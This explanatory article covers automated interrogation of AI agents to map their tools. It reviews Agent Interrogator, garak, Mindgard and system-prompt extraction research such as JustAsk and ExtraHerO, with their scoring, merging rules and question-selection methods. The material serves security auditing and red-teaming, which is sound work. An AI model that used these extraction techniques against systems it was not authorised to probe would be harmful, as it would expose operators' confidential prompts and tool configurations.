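# Discovering an AI agent's tools by questioning it: how automated interrogation works, and how complete and accurate its results are

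## What is there to discover, and why can an agent describe its own tools?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act on their results. A tool is a function, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email. Tools largely determine what an agent can do outside the conversation, because a model without them can only write text. But people who use or evaluate an agent often have no list of its tools.

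Automated interrogation is a way to reconstruct that list from outside. A program, the interrogator, sends questions to the agent under study, the target. The interrogator analyses each reply, usually with its own language model, and chooses the next question based on that analysis. The result is a profile, a structured record of what the target can apparently do and with which tools. *Interrogators* (Samson, 2025), a paper for the security training organisation SANS Institute, introduced an open-source program of this kind called Agent Interrogator. The program asks first about broad abilities and then about the tools behind each.

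Several groups might want such a map. An outside auditor may see an agent only as its customers see it, and a company considering buying one may have little more than a sales description. The program's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), *Agent Interrogator*, is aimed at security researchers, red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and security staff who audit what an agent can do. An agent's own operator can also lose track of its tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which servers offer tools to agents, somebody else may run the server and change what it offers. The protocol's specification recommends, but does not require, that applications show users which tools the model can reach.

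### How a tool call works

A language model produces text and doesn't run code itself, so the software around it has to run the tools it calls. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes this process in five steps. The software sends the model the user's message and definitions of the available tools. The model returns a call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The software runs the tool's code with those arguments. It then sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before. Finally, the model either writes its answer or requests another call.

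Take a bank's customer-service agent that can search transactions. The definition of that tool might look like this, in OpenAI's format less two housekeeping fields:

```json
{
  "name": "search_transactions",
  "description": "Search an account's transactions, newest first.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Account to search"},
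      "start_date": {"type": "string", "description": "Earliest date, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "limit": {"type": "integer", "description": "Maximum number of results"}
    },
    "required": ["account_id", "start_date"]
  }
}
```

The model can read everything in that block. The name and description indicate what the tool is for. Each parameter has a name, a type and a short explanation. The last line makes the account and start date required, so the limit is optional. If a customer asks what she has spent since the start of September, the model can fill in the account and date, omit the limit and submit the call. It cannot read the code that performs the search or the checks on whether this customer may see that account. The definition also doesn't describe what the tool returns, apart from two words about ordering.

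A definition can also leave out part of the function it describes. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the software already has. For example, if an earlier menu has identified the customer's order, the refund tool should show the model no parameters, and the code should supply the order number. OpenAI also advises combining functions that always run in sequence. An agent that describes its tools faithfully will therefore describe their definitions, which may differ from the functions in the code.

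The agent's developers may not have written the definitions themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes a message flow in which the agent's software acts as a client and asks a server for its list of tools. The server returns the definitions, and the model selects a tool. The client then forwards the call to the server and gives the model the result. Anyone the server accepts as a client can therefore get the list directly, while someone who can only chat with the agent has to question it.

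### Does the definition cover what the tool returns?

Interrogators report tools' return formats, but the target's model may have no information about them. The profile that Agent Interrogator builds has a return-type field for every tool, and the sample output on its PyPI page gives a web search tool the return type "list[SearchResult]". Whether such an entry is as reliable as the tool's name depends on the documentation that the agent's developers followed.

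Anthropic's *Define tools* and OpenAI's function-calling guide list the fields of an ordinary tool definition, and Google Cloud's *FunctionDeclaration* does the same for Google's models. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* covers a newer mode, in which the model writes a small JavaScript program that calls several tools and processes their results. None of these documents requires every tool definition to include a return format, and neither does MCP.

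| Documentation | Fields for the input side | Field for the return format |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary function calling | name, description, parameters | None among the listed fields |
| OpenAI, programmatic tool calling | name, description, parameters | `output_schema`, recommended where results have a predictable structure |
| Anthropic | name, description, input schema, optional example inputs | None among the listed fields |
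| Google Cloud | name; description and parameters optional | `response`, optional |
| Model Context Protocol | name, description, input schema | `outputSchema`, optional; a server that declares one must return results that fit it |

A developer can still put the information into the description. Anthropic's example of a good definition, for a stock-price tool, specifies that the tool returns the latest trade price in US dollars. OpenAI's inventory example for programmatic calling names the result's two fields in the description and declares them again in the schema.

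It is less clear that a declared output schema always reaches the model. When a developer connects an MCP server to OpenAI's service, the record that lists the server's tools has fields for name, description, input schema and annotations, but none for an output schema, according to OpenAI's developer reference. The model does not necessarily read that record, but the missing field is a reason for doubt. *API developer functions*, an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an informal trial with a weather tool that had an output schema, and concludes that one small model seemed unaware of the schema and a later one seemed to know it. The evidence is thin, because the later model could have given its answer without seeing the schema. It mentioned temperature units, which were also in the tool's description, and weather "conditions", which are easy to guess for a weather tool and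 which the supposedly unaware model had also mentioned unprompted.

If neither a schema nor the description covers a tool's result, the model can still have seen a result if it has already called the tool in the same conversation. Otherwise, the model infers any return type in the profile from the tool's name and purpose. For example, the bank's agent might report that its search returns a list of transactions with date, amount and merchant, which is probably right even though nothing in the tool's definition supports it.

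### Why asking works at all

Tool definitions usually sit in the text that the model reads before it writes each reply. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, in a syntax it has trained the model on. Anthropic's service builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and the developer's own instructions. A model can therefore restate its tool definitions much as it can summarise a contract that a user has pasted in. It needs no insight into its own workings to do this, so there is more reason to trust its answer than when it is asked why it behaved as it did.

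Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same interface from the security side in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*. Each tool exposes a name, a functional description and its parameters to the agent. The model uses the descriptions to select a tool and then to turn the user's request into arguments. Because the agent needs these definitions to use its tools properly, a developer can instruct the model not to discuss them but can't simply remove them.

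Developers are encouraged to write detailed tool descriptions. Anthropic calls them by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information that the model gets. This detail helps the model choose the right tool, but it also gives the model more to repeat when somebody asks about its tools.

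Developers also have reasons to leave tool definitions out of the model's context, because definitions take up room and OpenAI bills them as input. As a soft suggestion, OpenAI's guide recommends keeping fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn. OpenAI also offers a search mechanism that loads rarely used tools only when the model needs them. If a tool's definition isn't in the context when the agent is questioned, the model can't restate it.

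Having the tool definitions in its context means the model can describe them accurately, but doesn't guarantee that it will. It may decline to answer, paraphrase a name until it is unrecognisable, or fill a gap with a guess.

### What a reply can mix together

Suppose the interrogator asks the bank's agent what it can do. The agent replies that it can look up transactions, help with a monthly budget, explain how overdraft fees work and send an alert when the balance runs low. The agent may have only one tool, even though it listed four abilities.

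Looking up transactions corresponds to the search tool defined above. Help with a budget is a capability, a broad kind of task that the agent says it can do. A capability may use one tool, several or none, and this one might combine the transaction search with arithmetic that the model does in its own text. The explanation of overdraft fees could come from training, since bank fees are a common subject in training text, or from a tool that searches the bank's help pages. The reply doesn't show which. The alert may be a product feature that the bank's app sends automatically, and the model may mention it because it is in the model's instructions.

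Even in a carefully designed agent, capabilities and tools do not correspond one-to-one. Anthropic recommends merging related operations into fewer tools, so that creating, reviewing and merging a proposed code change become a single tool with an "action" parameter. An agent built that way could truthfully claim three capabilities with one tool. Conversely, "I can manage your email" could describe a dozen tools. In the demonstration reply on the PyPI page, the agent offers help with "web searches, file operations, and calculations", which are three capabilities rather than tools, and it may not need a tool for the calculations.

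From the outside, a tool can also look like a product feature. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes tools that the developer's application runs from tools that Anthropic runs on its own infrastructure, such as web search, where the cited results come back in the same response. Web search is a tool because the model calls it, regardless of whose computer runs it, though a user who sees the results may think of them as part of the product. The low-balance alert is not a tool if the bank's app sends it without any call from the model.

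### Black-box access and the two scores

Black-box access is the ability to send messages to the target and read its replies, without access to its code, configuration or logs. Zang and colleagues define a strict version in which an attacker who wants the data behind a tool sees only final responses, not the system prompt, the choice of tool, the arguments or the tool's output. Agent Interrogator works within similar limits because it connects to a target only through a function that takes a message as text and returns the reply as text. An application that displays each tool call gives its users somewhat more access.

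To judge a profile, someone has to compare it with the ground truth, the target's real tool list as its code or configuration records it. Two scores describe the comparison:

- recall = real tools that appear in the profile ÷ all real tools
- precision = distinct profile entries that correspond to real tools ÷ all distinct profile entries

Suppose the bank's agent has ten tools, and its profile has nine entries after duplicates are removed. Eight entries match different real tools, and the ninth is the low-balance alert, which the interrogator has mistaken for a tool. Recall is 8/10, or 80%, because two tools are missing, and precision is 8/9, or about 89%, because the alert isn't a tool. The missing tools are probably the greater worry for a security tester because the profile gives no sign of them, whereas someone who tries to use the alert as a tool may notice the mistake.

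Both scores depend on how the scorer decides whether an entry corresponds to a real tool. An entry called "transaction lookup" that takes an account and a date surely matches the search tool. "Account management" might match several tools or none, and a lenient scorer will report better figures than a strict one from the same profile. Comparing names does not settle the question, because the name the model reads can differ from the one on the server's own list. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a single server, but two servers can each have a tool called "search". Software that combines them should tell the two tools apart, for instance by adding a prefix to each name. Neither score covers details such as parameters, so a profile with every tool's name right and every parameter wrong could still score 100% on both.

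The ground truth can also vary. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server's list of tools may change over time and may depend on the authorisation sent with the request. A tester logged in as a customer and an engineer logged in as an administrator can see different lists, both correct. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the account used and the date of the test.

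Calculating either score requires the ground truth, and anyone who had it would have little need to interrogate the agent. The people who most want a map of an agent's tools therefore have to rely on scores from tests on other agents whose tools are known. Samson ran such tests on a deliberately insecure practice agent for banking, on a version of it with Gmail tools that arrived through an MCP server, and on a version with no tools at all. For the version with no tools, recall is undefined because there is nothing to find, and any tool in the profile is invented.

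## How does an interrogation loop work, step by step?

Agent Interrogator uses its own language model to turn each reply from the target into structured records, which ordinary code then adds to the profile. Samson described this design in a paper that the SANS Internet Storm Center lists as a master's student's research. A later version, 0.2.0 (2026), changed how the program combines repeated descriptions of the same tool, which affects how far a reader can trust the details in a profile.

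### The callback

Agent Interrogator has no built-in way to reach a particular agent, so the tester writes a callback, a function that sends messages to the agent and returns its replies. In the PyPI example for an agent with a web API, the callback posts the question to the agent's address, adds an access key if the tester has one, and extracts the reply from the response. It raises an error if the server reports a failure. The project also has sample callbacks for agents that run as a local process and for agents reachable only through a web page. The web page sample uses browser automation software to type the questions.

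The callback affects what ends up in the profile. A web service may return a log of tool calls or a list of sources alongside its answer, but the example callback keeps only the answer. The analysing model doesn't receive the rest unless the tester adds it to the returned text. The access key also affects the profile, since the tools can depend on the account.

The callback also affects whether the target remembers earlier questions. The example on PyPI sends each question without the earlier conversation or an ID for it. It keeps one network session open, so a server that recognises visitors by cookie could still link the messages. Any other server will treat each question as the start of a new conversation, so a request for "any other tools" will have no earlier answer to refer to. A tester who gets the same three tools in every reply should check whether the server links the messages before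 concluding that the agent has only three.

### Capabilities first, then tools

The split between a first stage for capabilities and a second for tools is probably useful because a broad question tends to get a broad answer. An agent that offers "help with your account" has not named a function, but it has given the interrogator a subject for a narrower question. In pseudocode, with `k` as the cap on cycles, the whole run looks roughly like this:

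```
profile = empty

# Stage 1: what can the agent do?
repeat at most k times:
    question = write_question(profile)
    reply    = callback(question)
    records  = analyse(reply)
    changed  = merge(records, profile.capabilities)
    if not changed: stop repeating

# Stage 2: which tools are behind each capability?
for each capability in profile.capabilities:
    repeat at most k times:
        question = write_question(capability)
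        reply    = callback(question)
        records  = analyse(reply)
        changed  = merge(records, capability.functions)
        if not changed: stop repeating

return profile
```

The `analyse` step calls the interrogator's own language model, and the `merge` step then applies fixed rules without a model. In version 0.2.0, the loop ends early if a cycle produces no new or updated entry, though one uninformative reply is not always a good reason to stop.

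If a tool is itself an agent, the second stage records it but doesn't look for that agent's own tools. In *Interrogators*, Samson makes finding those tools a priority for future work, and the project lists it among the jobs open to outside contributors. The pseudocode would need a third loop that runs the entire procedure again on each agent it finds.

### How many questions a run can take

The cap is a setting called `max_iterations`. It is 5 in PyPI's examples and was also 5 in Samson's tests. PyPI describes it only as "Maximum discovery cycles", which could mean five cycles for each loop in the pseudocode or five for the entire run.

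The first reading is more plausible because of the early stop. A loop that finds something in its first cycle needs a second cycle to confirm that there is nothing more to find. An agent with three capabilities, each with at least one tool, therefore needs two cycles in the first stage and two for each capability, or eight in total. PyPI's demonstration expects three capabilities with a cap of five, so if the cap covered the whole run, such a run could never finish normally. This is an inference from how the parts fit together, and the formula below depends on it.

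Let *c* be the number of capabilities that the first stage records. That stage asks at most *k* questions. The second stage asks at most *k* questions about each capability, or *kc* altogether. The most that a run can ask is therefore

*k* + *kc* = *k*(1 + *c*)

With a cap of 5 and three capabilities, the limit is 5 × 4 = 20 questions. Doubling the cap to 10 raises the limit to 40.

Many runs will take fewer questions. With a cap of at least two, the shortest possible run has one question that finds all the capabilities, one that finds no more, and one for each capability, if none of them has any tools. That makes *c* + 2 questions, or five for the agent with three capabilities. An agent that rewords its answers can lengthen a run, because the loop counts an updated entry as progress. If each reply adds a little detail to a description, the loop can reach its cap without finding another tool.

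The limit grows with the number of capabilities, not the number of tools. If an agent with twelve email tools describes them all as one capability, "managing your email", a run with a cap of 5 asks at most ten questions. Only five of those are about tools, and the replies have to cover twelve functions and all their parameters. If the same agent lists twelve separate capabilities, the limit is 65 questions, with up to five for each tool. The number of questions available for each tool in the second stage therefore depends on how the agent groups its abilities in the first. This may have contributed to the missing Gmail tools in Samson's tests, which he attributed to a cap that was too low.

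The formula counts messages to the target. The interrogator also calls its own model at least once for every reply, and the tester pays for those calls separately. The message count matters when a website limits how many messages a visitor can send, but a tester with free access to the target may care only about the number of model calls.

### How a reply becomes a record

Suppose the first stage has recorded "transaction lookup" as a capability of the bank's agent, and the interrogator now asks what the agent uses for it. The agent replies: "I use search_transactions for that. I need the account and how far back to look, and I can cap the number of results." The analysing model might turn this invented reply into the following record:

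```json
{
  "name": "search_transactions",
  "description": "Looks up transactions on an account.",
  "parameters": [
    {"name": "account_id", "type": "string", "required": true},
    {"name": "start_date", "type": "string", "required": true},
    {"name": "limit", "type": "integer", "required": false}
  ],
  "return_type": "list[Transaction]"
}
```

The program files the record under "transaction lookup" and gives it an identifier. The input side of this record happens to match the tool's real definition, but only the tool's name comes word for word from the target. The agent mentioned "the account", which the analysing model turned into a text parameter called `account_id`. It could as easily have chosen `account_number`. The agent didn't mention any types, or what the search returns. The program records a value in the same form whether the target supplied it or the analysing model filled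 it in, so someone who reads only the profile can't tell which happened.

PyPI's own demonstration has an extreme case of this. Its callback answers every question with the same sentence about web searches, file operations and calculations, without contacting an agent. Yet the expected output printed below it contains a tool called `search_web`, with a `query` parameter and a `max_results` parameter that defaults to 5, none of which appear in that sentence. Somebody probably typed the output by hand as an illustration, because its label "Function Return Types" doesn't match the label in the code that is supposed to print it. If a real run did produce that output, the analysing model invented the tool and its parameters. Testing an agent without tools therefore checks the analysing model as well as the target.

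The tester chooses the analysing model. Samson used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the program also works with models on the tester's own computer, so the target's replies don't go to another company. By default, the program sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to a low 0.1. OpenAI's newer reasoning models accept only 1.0, so the program leaves the setting out for them. With those models, two analyses of an identical reply may differ more, so a difference between two profiles is weaker evidence about the target.

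None of the profile entry fields that PyPI lists records the reply an entry came from. To trace `account_id` back to the words "the account", the tester has to run the program in verbose mode, which prints the prompts and responses, and keep the log. This seems worth doing on any run whose parameters somebody intends to use.

### What happens when the target describes a tool again

Several cycles about one capability usually produce several descriptions of the same tool. The version Samson tested did not update an earlier record when more detail emerged, and *Interrogators* reports occasional duplicate or malformed entries as a result. One tool appeared under the garbled name "checkGetUserTransactions" in three of 20 runs. Samson published in October 2025, and version 0.1.1 on PyPI dates from 28 July that year, so he presumably tested that version or one close to it.

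Version 0.2.0 looks for an existing record with the same identifier before it stores a new one. If it finds one, it merges the two field by field. It keeps the richer description and combines the parameter lists, treating parameters as the same only if both name and type match. Once any description marks a parameter as required, it stays required.

The table applies these rules to the record above and to a hypothetical second description from the target that includes a nonexistent `category` parameter and wrongly lists the limit as required.

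| Field | First description | Second description | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "Looks up transactions on an account." | "Searches an account's transactions, newest first, with optional filters." | The second, if "richer" means more detailed |
| `account_id` | string, required | string, required | string, required |
| `start_date` | string, required | date, required | Two entries, one string and one date |
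| `limit` | integer, optional | integer, required | integer, required |
| `category` | (not mentioned) | string, optional | string, optional |

The real tool has three parameters, and the merged record has five. If a third reply describes the tool perfectly, its description may replace the old one, but nothing else in the record improves. The combined list still includes `category`, because the rules can add parameters to the record but can't remove one that a later reply leaves out. The limit is still marked as required, and the start date still appears twice.

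Agents often leave details out of their answers, so a parameter's absence from one reply is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. This is a good argument for keeping every parameter that any description has mentioned. Suppose, using made-up rates, that each description independently omits a given real parameter 30% of the time and includes an invented one 5% of the time. After five descriptions, the chance that the record still lacks the real parameter is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, and the chance that it contains at least one invention is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A program that kept only the latest description would have a 30% chance of missing the real parameter and a 5% chance of including an invention.

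The merging rules reduce one kind of error but increase another, and the effect grows with longer runs. That is reasonable for a tester who wants a list of things to check and will check them, but less so for someone who reads the finished profile as documentation. The rule on required parameters follows a similar logic, since a call with an unnecessary value may still work, while a call missing a necessary one usually fails.

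### Whether two descriptions count as one tool

The table assumes that the program recognises both descriptions as the same tool, for which it relies on the identifier. According to PyPI, the identifier is the first twelve characters of a hash, a code that a fixed procedure computes from some text. The same text always produces the same code, and changing one character produces an unrelated one. For a capability, the text is its normalised name, and for a tool it also includes the parameter signature and return type.

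The two descriptions in the table have different parameters. If the program hashes each description as it arrives, they get different identifiers, and the profile ends up with two tools called `search_transactions` instead of one merged record. The return type, often the field with the least evidence, can cause the same split. If an agent guesses "a list" in one reply and "a list of transactions" in the next, the profile could list the same tool twice. The invented `category` parameter remains in this case too, in the second record.

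The identifier may be less strict than PyPI's description suggests. If two records could merge only when their parameters were identical, the rule for combining parameter lists would have almost nothing to combine. Perhaps the signature covers only part of the parameter list, or the program has another way of matching records. To check whether records with different parameters can merge, a tester can write a callback that returns prepared replies, two of which describe the same tool but differ in one parameter, and count the tools in the resulting profile.

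If the program merges records of the same tool, it must either recompute the identifier, which changes whenever the record gains a parameter, or keep the first one, which depends on how the target first described the tool. Either way, two runs on an unchanged agent can give the same tool different identifiers. The recommendation on PyPI is to match profiles by identifier to see what has changed between runs or versions of an agent. If the target's description includes an invented `category` parameter in only one run, that comparison could show one tool removed and another added.

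Matching by name alone would avoid that problem, but it could treat different tools as the same one. Tools from different MCP servers can share a name, and their parameters may be the only sign that they are different functions. Including the parameters in the identifier keeps such tools apart. A sensible compromise is to match by name first, then check by hand every case where the names match but the identifiers differ.

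A garbled name such as "checkGetUserTransactions" would still get a different identifier from the correctly named tool, unless the normalisation removes whole words, which would be unusual. Version 0.2.0 therefore probably fixes duplicates that share a name and signature but leaves garbled names as separate entries. Capabilities can be duplicated too. If the bank's agent offers "budget help" in one reply and "budget planning" in the next, the profile gains two capabilities, and each gets its own round of up to *k* questions in the second stage. With a cap of 5, that synonym can add five questions. Both capabilities may then lead to `search_transactions`, which can appear under each because the profile files tools by capability.

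### Asking once, and counting mentions

Automatic discovery can be much simpler than this. garak, an open-source program that scans language models for security weaknesses, includes `agent_breaker`, a test module for agents. The module normally reads the agent's purpose and tools from a file the tester wrote. If the file lists no tools, the module asks the agent what tools it has and can also ask about its purpose. A language model then converts the reply into the file's format, which has a name and a description for each tool.

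garak's documentation describes no follow-up questions, so discovery apparently takes one or two messages where Agent Interrogator may take 20. The format has no field for parameters or return types, which rules out the merging errors above along with the information itself. The cost is that the whole list depends on how the target answers a single question. The rest of the module works through the tools on that list one by one, and it will never test a tool that the reply left out. An operator who knows the real tools can avoid the risk by putting them in the file, and garak then has no need to ask.

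Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, has a tool-discovery command that sends the target a series of questions. The results page lists the tools that the target mentioned most, along with their parameters. The tester can also open the questions and replies that revealed a tool, and so easily check whether the agent named `account_id` or only referred to "the account". The same check in Agent Interrogator requires a verbose log.

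Mention counts preserve information that Agent Interrogator discards when it merges replies. Suppose the bank's agent describes its search tool in ten replies and includes `category` in only one of them. In a merged profile, `category` looks as reliable as `account_id`, but a count of one in ten would give a reader reason to doubt it. Mindgard's documentation refers to counts for tools. It is unclear whether the ranking also covers individual parameters, but counting mentions would work for both.

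A frequently mentioned tool may still not exist, though. The replies all come from one model reading the same instructions, so they are not independent evidence. If those instructions mention the app's low-balance alert, the agent may bring it up in nearly every reply, and the alert will rank above real tools even though the agent cannot call it. A real tool with a narrow purpose, on the other hand, is likely to rank too low. A function that reopens a closed dispute might come up once in 50 replies, because few questions lead to it, and would rank at the bottom with invented tools. The ranking also depends on the questions, since an interrogator that asks mostly about payments will collect more mentions of payment tools, however many other tools the agent has.

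## How does the interrogator choose its next question?

An interrogator with a fixed list of questions can't follow up a tool name that it first sees in a reply. PyPI credits Agent Interrogator with "smart prompt adaptation" without explaining it, but similar programs and research prototypes adapt their questions by some mixture of five rules:

- Ask for fields still missing from the profile.
- Go from broad capabilities to single tools.
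- Reuse names that the agent gave in earlier replies.
- Change the wording or the topic after an uninformative reply.
- Choose the types of question that have worked best so far.

A program needs a list of what a complete profile contains before it can ask for what is missing. Promptfoo's *Target Discovery* documents a program whose list has four subjects: the target's purpose, its limitations, its tools and how it sees its users. The program sends questions and evaluates the replies until it has enough on all four. Agent Interrogator's profile is more detailed, down to a default value for each parameter. A program that checks only whether it has learned something about "tools" might stop after finding three. A program with a field for every parameter would keep asking about those three, but its empty fields wouldn't reveal that a fourth tool exists.

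### Three of the rules in one exchange

Suppose the bank's agent also has tools for disputed card payments and answers every question willingly. An invented run of four cycles might go like this:

| Cycle | Subject of the question | What the reply adds | What the profile still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's main tasks | Two capabilities, transaction lookup and disputed payments | All tools |
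| 2 | The functions behind disputed payments | `open_dispute`, which needs a transaction and a reason, and `get_dispute` | Exact parameters, return types |
| 3 | The parameters of those two functions | `transaction_id` and `reason` for `open_dispute`, `dispute_id` for `get_dispute`, all text | Return types |
| 4 | Other functions that take a `dispute_id` | `add_evidence`, which takes a `dispute_id` and a file | Return types, tools for transaction lookup |

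In the second cycle, the interrogator takes a capability and asks which tools provide it. In the third, it uses those tools' names to ask for missing fields. In the fourth, it reuses a parameter name and finds a tool that the agent hadn't mentioned when asked about disputes in general. This can work because functions that act on the same record often share an identifier.

The interrogator should reuse only names that appear word for word in the agent's replies. If the analysing model made up `dispute_id` from the phrase "the dispute" and a later question used it, the agent might adopt the name. Its reply would then seem to confirm a name that came from the interrogator.

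The third cycle improves the records of two known tools but doesn't raise recall, whereas the fourth adds a tool. With a cap of five cycles, each question about details takes the place of one that might have found another tool. A tester who wants an inventory should probably ask about further tools first and parameters later, but one who plans to try unusual inputs on each tool needs the parameters sooner.

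Some fields should stay empty. The definition of the bank's search tool gives no default values, and a tool can have no parameters at all. Ordinary tool definitions often omit return types too, so an interrogator that keeps asking for one may eventually get a guess. It would help if the interrogator recorded whether a field is empty because it hasn't asked or because the agent had no answer, and in the second case stopped after one or two attempts.

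The best next step after an uninformative reply depends on what was wrong with the reply. If the agent answered vaguely, a narrower question may help. If it repeated tools it had already listed, the topic may be exhausted, and it is better to ask about another capability in the next cycle. If it declined to answer, the interrogator can record the refusal and move on. Agent Interrogator stops early after a single uninformative reply, so it can't reword the question within that loop.

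### Estimating what a question would reveal

When several gaps remain, an interrogator can estimate which question would reduce its uncertainty most. Statisticians call this quantity expected information gain (EIG). If *θ* is the unknown truth and *y* is the reply, then

EIG = H(*y*) − E[H(*y* | *θ*)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and E averages over what the truth might be. H(*y*) is high when the interrogator can't predict the reply. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the interrogator knew the truth, for instance because the agent sometimes answers wrongly.

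Suppose the interrogator estimates a 50% chance that an email agent can delete messages and a 98% chance that it can send them. If the agent always answers correctly, a yes-or-no question about deletion has an expected gain of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers, while a question about sending has an expected gain of only 0.14 bits. The interrogator should therefore ask about deletion. If the agent answers wrongly one time in ten, the expected gain from the deletion question falls to about 0.53 bits, which is still more than the gain from asking about sending.

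*BED-LLM* (2025) applies this method to language models, which it argues are otherwise poor at adapting their questions to what they have learned. The program chooses the question with the highest expected gain, updates its beliefs after the answer and repeats. It won substantially more games of 20 Questions with a variety of models. Scoring every possible question is impossible, so in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) a model proposes up to 15 questions that should each split the remaining candidates roughly in half, and the program estimates the gain from each. Once one or two candidates are left, it asks about one of them directly. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) instead trains the model that asks the questions, in games of up to 20 turns.

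An agent can have many tools, whereas 20 Questions has one hidden answer. With 30 candidate tools, there are 2³⁰ possible lists, or more than a billion. If the agent is equally likely to have or lack each tool, independently of the others, it takes 30 yes-or-no questions to establish the list. A cooperative agent might name a dozen tools in reply to one open question, but the expected gain from an open question is hard to calculate because the interrogator needs a probability for every reply the agent might give. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* uses 20 Questions partly because yes-or-no answers make the gain easy to estimate.

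The method also needs a list of candidate tools, which may omit unusual ones. It is probably most useful late in a run, when open questions no longer reveal new tools and the interrogator must choose which suspected tools to ask about.

### Choosing by past success

An interrogator can also learn which types of question work on a particular target. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes JustAsk, a program that does this to recover system prompts, which often contain an agent's tool definitions. The program adapts only its choice among 28 fixed, hand-designed question types, half of which take one message and half several.

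The difficulty is that a type that failed once may have been unlucky, while one that has worked several times may still not be the best. A gambler with a row of unfamiliar slot machines has the same problem, which is why computer scientists call it the multi-armed bandit problem. JustAsk uses a standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each question type *s* a score:

UCB(*s*) = *r̄ₛ* + *c* √(ln *N* / *nₛ*)

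In this formula, *nₛ* is the number of attempts with that type, *r̄ₛ* is the share of them that succeeded, and *N* is the total number of attempts. The program next uses the type with the highest score. The square-root term gives a bonus to types with few attempts, and the constant *c* sets the size of that bonus. JustAsk uses *c* = √2.

Take an interrogator that has made ten attempts with three types of question:

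| Question type | Successes | Mean success | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 4 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.82 |
| B | 0 in 1 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| C | 2 in 5 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The interrogator next asks a question of type B, even though B failed the only time it was tried, because one failure is little evidence. If B fails again, its score falls to 1.55, and the interrogator returns to A, whose score is then 1.84. If B succeeds, its score is 2.05 and the interrogator uses it again.

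In tool discovery, a success could be a reply that adds at least one tool to the profile. The standard formula assumes that each type of question has a fixed chance of success, but here the chance falls as the tools run out. Suppose A's three successes found every tool that type A questions can reveal. After two more failures, A still has a mean of 0.50, higher than C's, although more type A questions would reveal nothing new. Counting only recent attempts would reduce this problem.

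The formula also needs more attempts than many runs allow. It divides by zero for any type the program has never tried, so programs usually try every type once before comparing scores. JustAsk has 28 types and a limit of 20 attempts per model, so it would run out of attempts before trying them all.

JustAsk's published pseudocode also suggests that the formula does no more than make the program take turns among the types. The program starts every type at zero, records each attempt as a success or a failure, and stops at the first success. Until then, every type has a mean of zero, so the scores differ only in how often the program has tried each type. Any better guidance must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the language model that reasons about the target before each attempt, unless the experiments used a different procedure. A tool interrogator has many tools to find and wouldn't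 stop at the first, so in this respect the formula suits it better than it suits JustAsk.

### How much guided selection helped

Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of questioning Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, about a system prompt they already knew. They scored the best text each method recovered by how closely its meaning matched the real prompt, with 1 as a perfect match.

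| Method | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| One question type throughout | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Random choice of type | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Guided choice of type | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

Repeating the plain request did not improve the score, but with only three attempts it still scored higher than guided choice. Guided choice reached 0.867 after five attempts, and random choice needed ten. Because the score counts only the best attempt, any method that varies its questions has more chances of a high result.

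Luck could explain much of guided choice's lead over random choice. Both methods reached exactly 0.867, so they may have found the same productive question type. If only one of the 28 types could produce that result, random choice would try it within five attempts about 17% of the time and within ten about 30%. The comparison covers a single model and doesn't report how much results varied between runs.

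Zheng and colleagues also compared the full program with the same agent without its framework on six other models. Each had five attempts in each of three runs. With the framework, similarity rose by an average of 10.6%. It rose from 0.73 to 0.92 on Llama 4 Scout and from 0.63 to 0.74 on Qwen 72B, but fell from 0.55 to 0.52 on Mistral Large. Only the gains on Llama and Qwen were clearly larger than the spread between runs. Because only the full program had the 28 question types, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing well among them.

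A fixed list can do better than an adaptive program on an easy target. With three attempts on DeepSeek V3, Raccoon, an older program that replays handwritten requests, scored 0.950 against JustAsk's 0.752. JustAsk scored higher on only one of the four models compared, GPT-4o, by 0.727 to 0.701. In a larger test of 41 models, 33 disclosed their instructions after a single request, as judged by whether repeated answers agreed. A selection rule adds little on such targets, so it would be sensible for a tool interrogator to start with a few fixed questions and adapt once they stop working.

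These figures measure how well the prompt text was recovered, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how many tools the text contained. A recovered prompt can be very close in meaning to the original and still omit one tool in ten. It is unknown how many extra tools guided selection would find per question.

### Splitting the task and monitoring the gain

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ExtraHerO, a program that divides a system prompt into parts and asks about each in turn. It starts from a template of what an agent's prompt usually contains: a role, an input format, a workflow, an output format, tools and constraints. For each tool, the template includes its name, its parameters and their meaning, its function, when to use it and an example.

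ExtraHerO first questions the target about its prompt as a whole and uses the result to identify the prompt's parts. It then asks about each part, with a separate question limit for each, and combines the recovered parts into one text. Within a part, one language model analyses each reply, updates the draft and describes what is still missing. Another uses that description to write the next question. The program also uses the parts it has already recovered as context for later questions, so if the workflow mentions a tool, it can ask about that tool when it reaches the part on tools.

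The program also monitors whether its questions are still producing anything. After each cycle, it calculates the information gain:

information gain = distinct words in the new draft that were not in the previous one ÷ distinct words in the previous draft

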